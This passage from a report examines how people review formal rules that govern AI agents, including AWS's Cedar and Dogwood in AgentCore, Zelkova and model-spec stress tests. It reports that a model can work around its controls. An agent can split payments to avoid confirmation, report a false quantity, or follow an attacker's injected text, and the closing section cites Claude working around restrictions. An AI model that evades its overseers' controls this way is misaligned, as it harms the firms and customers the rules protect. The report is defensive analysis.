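The method works best when the candidates disagree about the cases that matter. If every candidate treats each payment separately, no single request will reveal that the agent can split a large payment into small ones. The method also takes time, since people who reached the right answer for temporal formulas typically judged 8 to 16 traces per task.

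In that experiment, people with no assumed knowledge of temporal logic used PICK to choose among formulas that trained people had written in earlier studies. They found the correct one in 56% of attempts, while 43% to 44% of the trained people's formulas had been correct. The comparison somewhat favors PICK, because choosing a formula by judging traces is easier than writing one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends the approach. A person labels traces and, when able, answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every formula that contradicts it, even from a pool of millions, so a single mistaken label could eliminate the right formula. PICK normally requires two votes before it eliminates a formula.

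Better structure may help people understand long rules. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) splits one long formula into levels of shorter ones, and users found complex tasks easier to understand in this form. Easier understanding does not necessarily mean that people find more errors, as the AutoSpec ratings illustrate.

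### An experiment that would settle the matter

Research at the engineering company Bosch comes closer to a workplace test. In *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021), participants pick out inconsistent specifications before and after an intervention, and answer questions about aids such as plain-language translations and highlighting. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) uses the same design, testing one group twice. Without a second group, researchers can't separate the effect of the aids from that of practice. Spotting inconsistencies is also not enough to judge rules, because consistent rules can still permit the wrong payments.

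A decisive experiment would plant known errors in realistic rule sets and count how many reviewers find. Participants should be people who approve such rules at work. Each rule set should contain perhaps 20 to 50 rules, with the firm's written requirements beside them. Some rule sets would be correct, and others would contain one error of a kind seen in practice or in earlier experiments, such as a missing □, a producer who can download other people's albums, or a limit that ignores earlier payments. Participants would know that errors were possible but not how common they were. Researchers would randomly assign them to read the rules alone, to read them with a plain-English version, to judge cases chosen by a solver as well, or to judge the same cases without seeing any rules. The last group is needed to test whether reading the rules adds anything. The main outcomes would be the share of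 planted errors that people find and correctly explain and the share of correct rule sets that they wrongly reject, since a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing detection rates of 40% and 60%, researchers would need about 97 independent judgements of faulty rule sets in each group. Several judgements from the same person are not independent, so a study with 10 or 14 participants would be far too small.

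## Rules in deployed systems

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells a system that turns English into symbolic rules and enforces them on agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its release to all customers in March 2026. AgentCore is a platform for running agents, and its Policy component decides which tool calls an agent may make. The rules are written in Cedar, the same language that AutoCedar writes.

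### Where the check sits

In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which blocks any call that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that a language model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits, because an attacker's text can override the instructions in its prompt. Checks scattered through the code of many tools are more robust than prompt instructions but hard to audit. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny. It can't control tools that the agent reaches by another route.

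One of AWS's example rules permits a bulk discount if the customer has Platinum status and orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't change, but the quantity and product types come from the model's own tool call. Although the rule can reject out-of-range values, it can't detect false ones, so if the agent reports 50 items for an order of five, the rule permits the discount. Only a check inside the discount tool could stop it.

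### Zelkova: comparing two rule sets

AWS used solvers to check access rules for years before it had agents to control. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that checks the rules for who can read a stored file or send a message to a queue. Zelkova translates two rule sets into formulas and uses SMT solvers to determine whether the first permits anything that the second does not. A customer can therefore express what the rules should allow as another rule set, which serves as an upper or lower bound. AutoCedar's ceilings and floors work the same way.

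In one example, rule set X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Rule set Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver proves that Y permits every request that X permits:

X → Y

The reverse is false. Under Y, a stranger can read the class list and even the answers, because the exception applies only to students. A reviewer who tested Y only on the cases in X would find no errors.

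Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected queries within 160 milliseconds, and AWS services already called it millions of times a day. A later Amazon article, *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, reports about a billion automated-reasoning checks a day across AWS. These figures are strong evidence that solvers can check real access rules quickly and at scale, but they don't show how many data leaks the checks prevented.

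Some of Zelkova's built-in targets are also conventions. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that one condition that makes a rule set "public" is allowing access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. The solver can prove which side of the threshold a rule set is on, but people have to choose the threshold. Most customers don't write their own targets, so a later AWS tool lists who outside the customer's account has access, and the customer decides whether each entry is intended.

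### What the solver checks in agent rules

In AgentCore, an administrator can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. A first check confirms that the tools and parameters in the rule exist. A solver-based tool called Cedar Analysis then looks for logical faults, and the model uses its findings to correct the rule. The May 2026 post gives these examples:

- A refund rule requires the customer's status to be both Gold and Platinum, so it can never permit anything. The author meant "or".
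- A discount rule accepts orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it permits every order.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 to Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 to Gold and Platinum customers. The second rule overrides the first, which therefore has no effect.

Cedar Analysis can also compare an old rule set with a new one. In the post's example, an editor adds a condition to an exception, so that the rule blocks discounts on limited-edition products only for orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the rule, although it looks stricter, because an order for 73 such items now gets the discount. The tool reports that the new rule set is "more permissive".

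Apart from this comparison, the checks don't need a reference for what the rules should permit. AWS can therefore offer them to customers who would never write a formal specification, but the checks miss any error that leaves a rule logically sound. For example, if the administrator asks for a limit of $500 and the model writes $5,000, the rule neither permits nor forbids everything, and it may not conflict with any other rule. AWS writes that organizations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended", but the solver can prove only what the rules permit, not whether the administrator intended it.

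InfoQ (2026) reports that Cedar's developers verified the language's specification with the proof assistant Lean and test the working implementation against it on random inputs. As with LEANGUARD, this concerns how the software applies a rule, not whether the rule is a good one. Customers can also turn the warnings off, as in an example command in Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* that sets validation to ignore all findings.

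### Rules about earlier steps

Cedar evaluates each call separately. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and transfers money to it. Each call would pass a rule that checks one call at a time, so AWS released a second language, Dogwood, which adds temporal conditions with data and time windows to Cedar. A Dogwood rule can permit a transfer only if the agent verified the caller's identity for the same account in the last 15 minutes.

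According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's solver-based analysis doesn't work on the temporal conditions that Dogwood adds. The rules that a payments agent most needs, such as limits on running totals, therefore get a weaker check.

Those rules are also easy to get wrong. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent with a $5,000 cap on transfers requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through and the agent moves $6,000. If the rule adds up requested transfers instead, the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway blocks it.

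AWS's documentation page *Temporal policies* warns that a rule can use only the current session's history, and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. Every count starts from zero in a new session. So a daily limit on small payments, which would stop the ten payments of 90 that rule 4 allows, holds only if something outside the rule controls when sessions begin. Time windows also can't exceed 24 hours, so a weekly limit is impossible.

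### What a person reviews

To write Dogwood policies, a language model splits a written policy document into separate rules, sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, and translates the rest. A compiler checks the syntax and names and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. The service then shows each finished rule next to its original sentence. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant" and leaves that judgement to the document's owner.

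Comparing a rule with its sentence can reveal a bad translation, but not a gap in the document. AWS's own example of a bank's customer-service agent has three rules about refunds:

1. The agent may issue refunds only during business hours, and only up to $2,500.
2. A refund over $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge within the last 30 minutes.
3. The agent may attempt at most three refunds on the same account in an hour.

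The translations match the sentences, but the approval applies to a charge and doesn't limit the amount or number of refunds. After one approval, the agent could refund the same charge three times at $2,500 each. Unless the refund tool has its own check, the bank could lose up to $7,500 without the agent breaking any rule. A reviewer who approves the sentences one by one has no reason to notice this gap.

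Another example blocks transfers that would bring the 12-hour total above $50,000. The document doesn't specify whether the total includes attempted transfers, so the translation counts them, which AWS calls the safer reading. But if the gateway blocks a $60,000 transfer, the attempt still counts, and every later transfer in that session fails for the next 12 hours, however small.

AWS also lists requirements that the service should set aside. For example, "Always act in the customer's best financial interest" contains no condition on any action. Removing a social security number from a note requires changing the note, but the gateway can only permit or deny. Dogwood has no calendar of weekends and bank holidays, and it can't count transfers across a customer's sessions. An author can sometimes make a vague requirement enforceable by choosing a number. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*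 advises replacing "when the amount is reasonable" with "when the amount is less than $10,000".

### What AWS has and hasn't measured

AWS claims in its May 2026 post that feedback from Cedar Analysis significantly improves the accuracy of the generated rules, but gives no figure. Neither that post nor the Dogwood guide reports how many harmful calls the rules have stopped in use, how many legitimate calls they have blocked, or how often reviewers correct a translation. The Cedar synthesis experiments measured accuracy, but AutoCedar has a reviewer approve a formal target first, so its results may not carry over to AgentCore.

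Customers could collect the missing data. AgentCore can run a temporal rule in a log-only mode, which records what the rule would have decided without blocking anything. A firm could run a new rule this way for a month, have staff label every call the rule would have blocked and a random sample of the rest, and estimate both error rates before enforcing it.

### Principles in plain language

AWS suggests putting the requirement to act in the customer's best interest in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training. Anthropic and OpenAI take this approach with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which state principles in ordinary language that developers use to train models and judge their answers. Such principles can cover honesty, harm and other requirements about meaning that symbolic rules can't express, and they can apply to situations nobody foresaw.

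The drawback is that a model has to interpret the principle each time. When two Cedar rules conflict, "forbid" always wins, and a solver can find the conflict by checking every possible request. Principles in a document may have no fixed order of priority, and no solver can check every conversation to which they might apply. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training then have to settle such conflicts at their own discretion.

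Researchers can still search for counterexamples by sampling. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated requests in which two legitimate values pull in different directions. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving sound business advice. The search worked like this:

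1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use.
2. Have three language models write a request for each pair, plus versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. After filtering, this gave more than 410,000 requests.
3. Collect answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
4. Have a language model score each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each value in the pair.
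5. Calculate the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value, and take the larger one as the measure of disagreement.

A request counted as high-disagreement if its disagreement measure was 1.5 or higher. For example, the measure is exactly 1.5 if six models score 1 and the other six score 4. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

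Disagreement between companies' models may only show that the companies want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which all five were supposed to follow. Three language models from different companies judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. Answers the judges found ambiguous counted as failures.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
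|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most. If five models give very different answers and none complies, the document may leave no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues examined such cases and found principles that contradict each other. Chance doesn't explain the pattern, because if the models failed independently and at least one failed 82.1% of the time, all five would fail together only about 0.2% of the time. But the models could also share a fault from similar training, so a joint failure doesn't prove that the document is inconsistent, though it is a reason to read it closely.

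The three judges often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five answers failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these splits to different readings of the same wording. An auditor can use these disagreements to find unclear passages, but the failure rates depend heavily on the choice of judges.

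In the synthesis loop's terms, this search is a verifier that can find errors but can't prove there are none. It covered less than 3% of the roughly 5.5 million pairs that the 3,307 values form, with only a few requests for each pair covered. The study is from 2025, so the rates may differ for current models and the current Model Spec. Once a conflict is found, someone still has to decide which principle should give way and then check that the new wording causes no other conflict.

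### The letter and the purpose of a restriction

An agent may satisfy the letter of a symbolic rule or written principle while defeating its purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions while pursuing a task. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The company identified these cases in its own testing and use, so they do not establish how common such behaviour is.

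A rule usually restricts actions, but its purpose is to bring about or prevent a result. For example, rule 4 requires a person to confirm payments above a limit. An agent can obey it by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, and the full sum then leaves the account without confirmation. To find such a fault, someone has to specify the purpose separately from the rule and search for sequences of permitted actions that violate it. If nobody can state the purpose formally, the firm has to rely on the agent's interpretation of it and on people who review the results.
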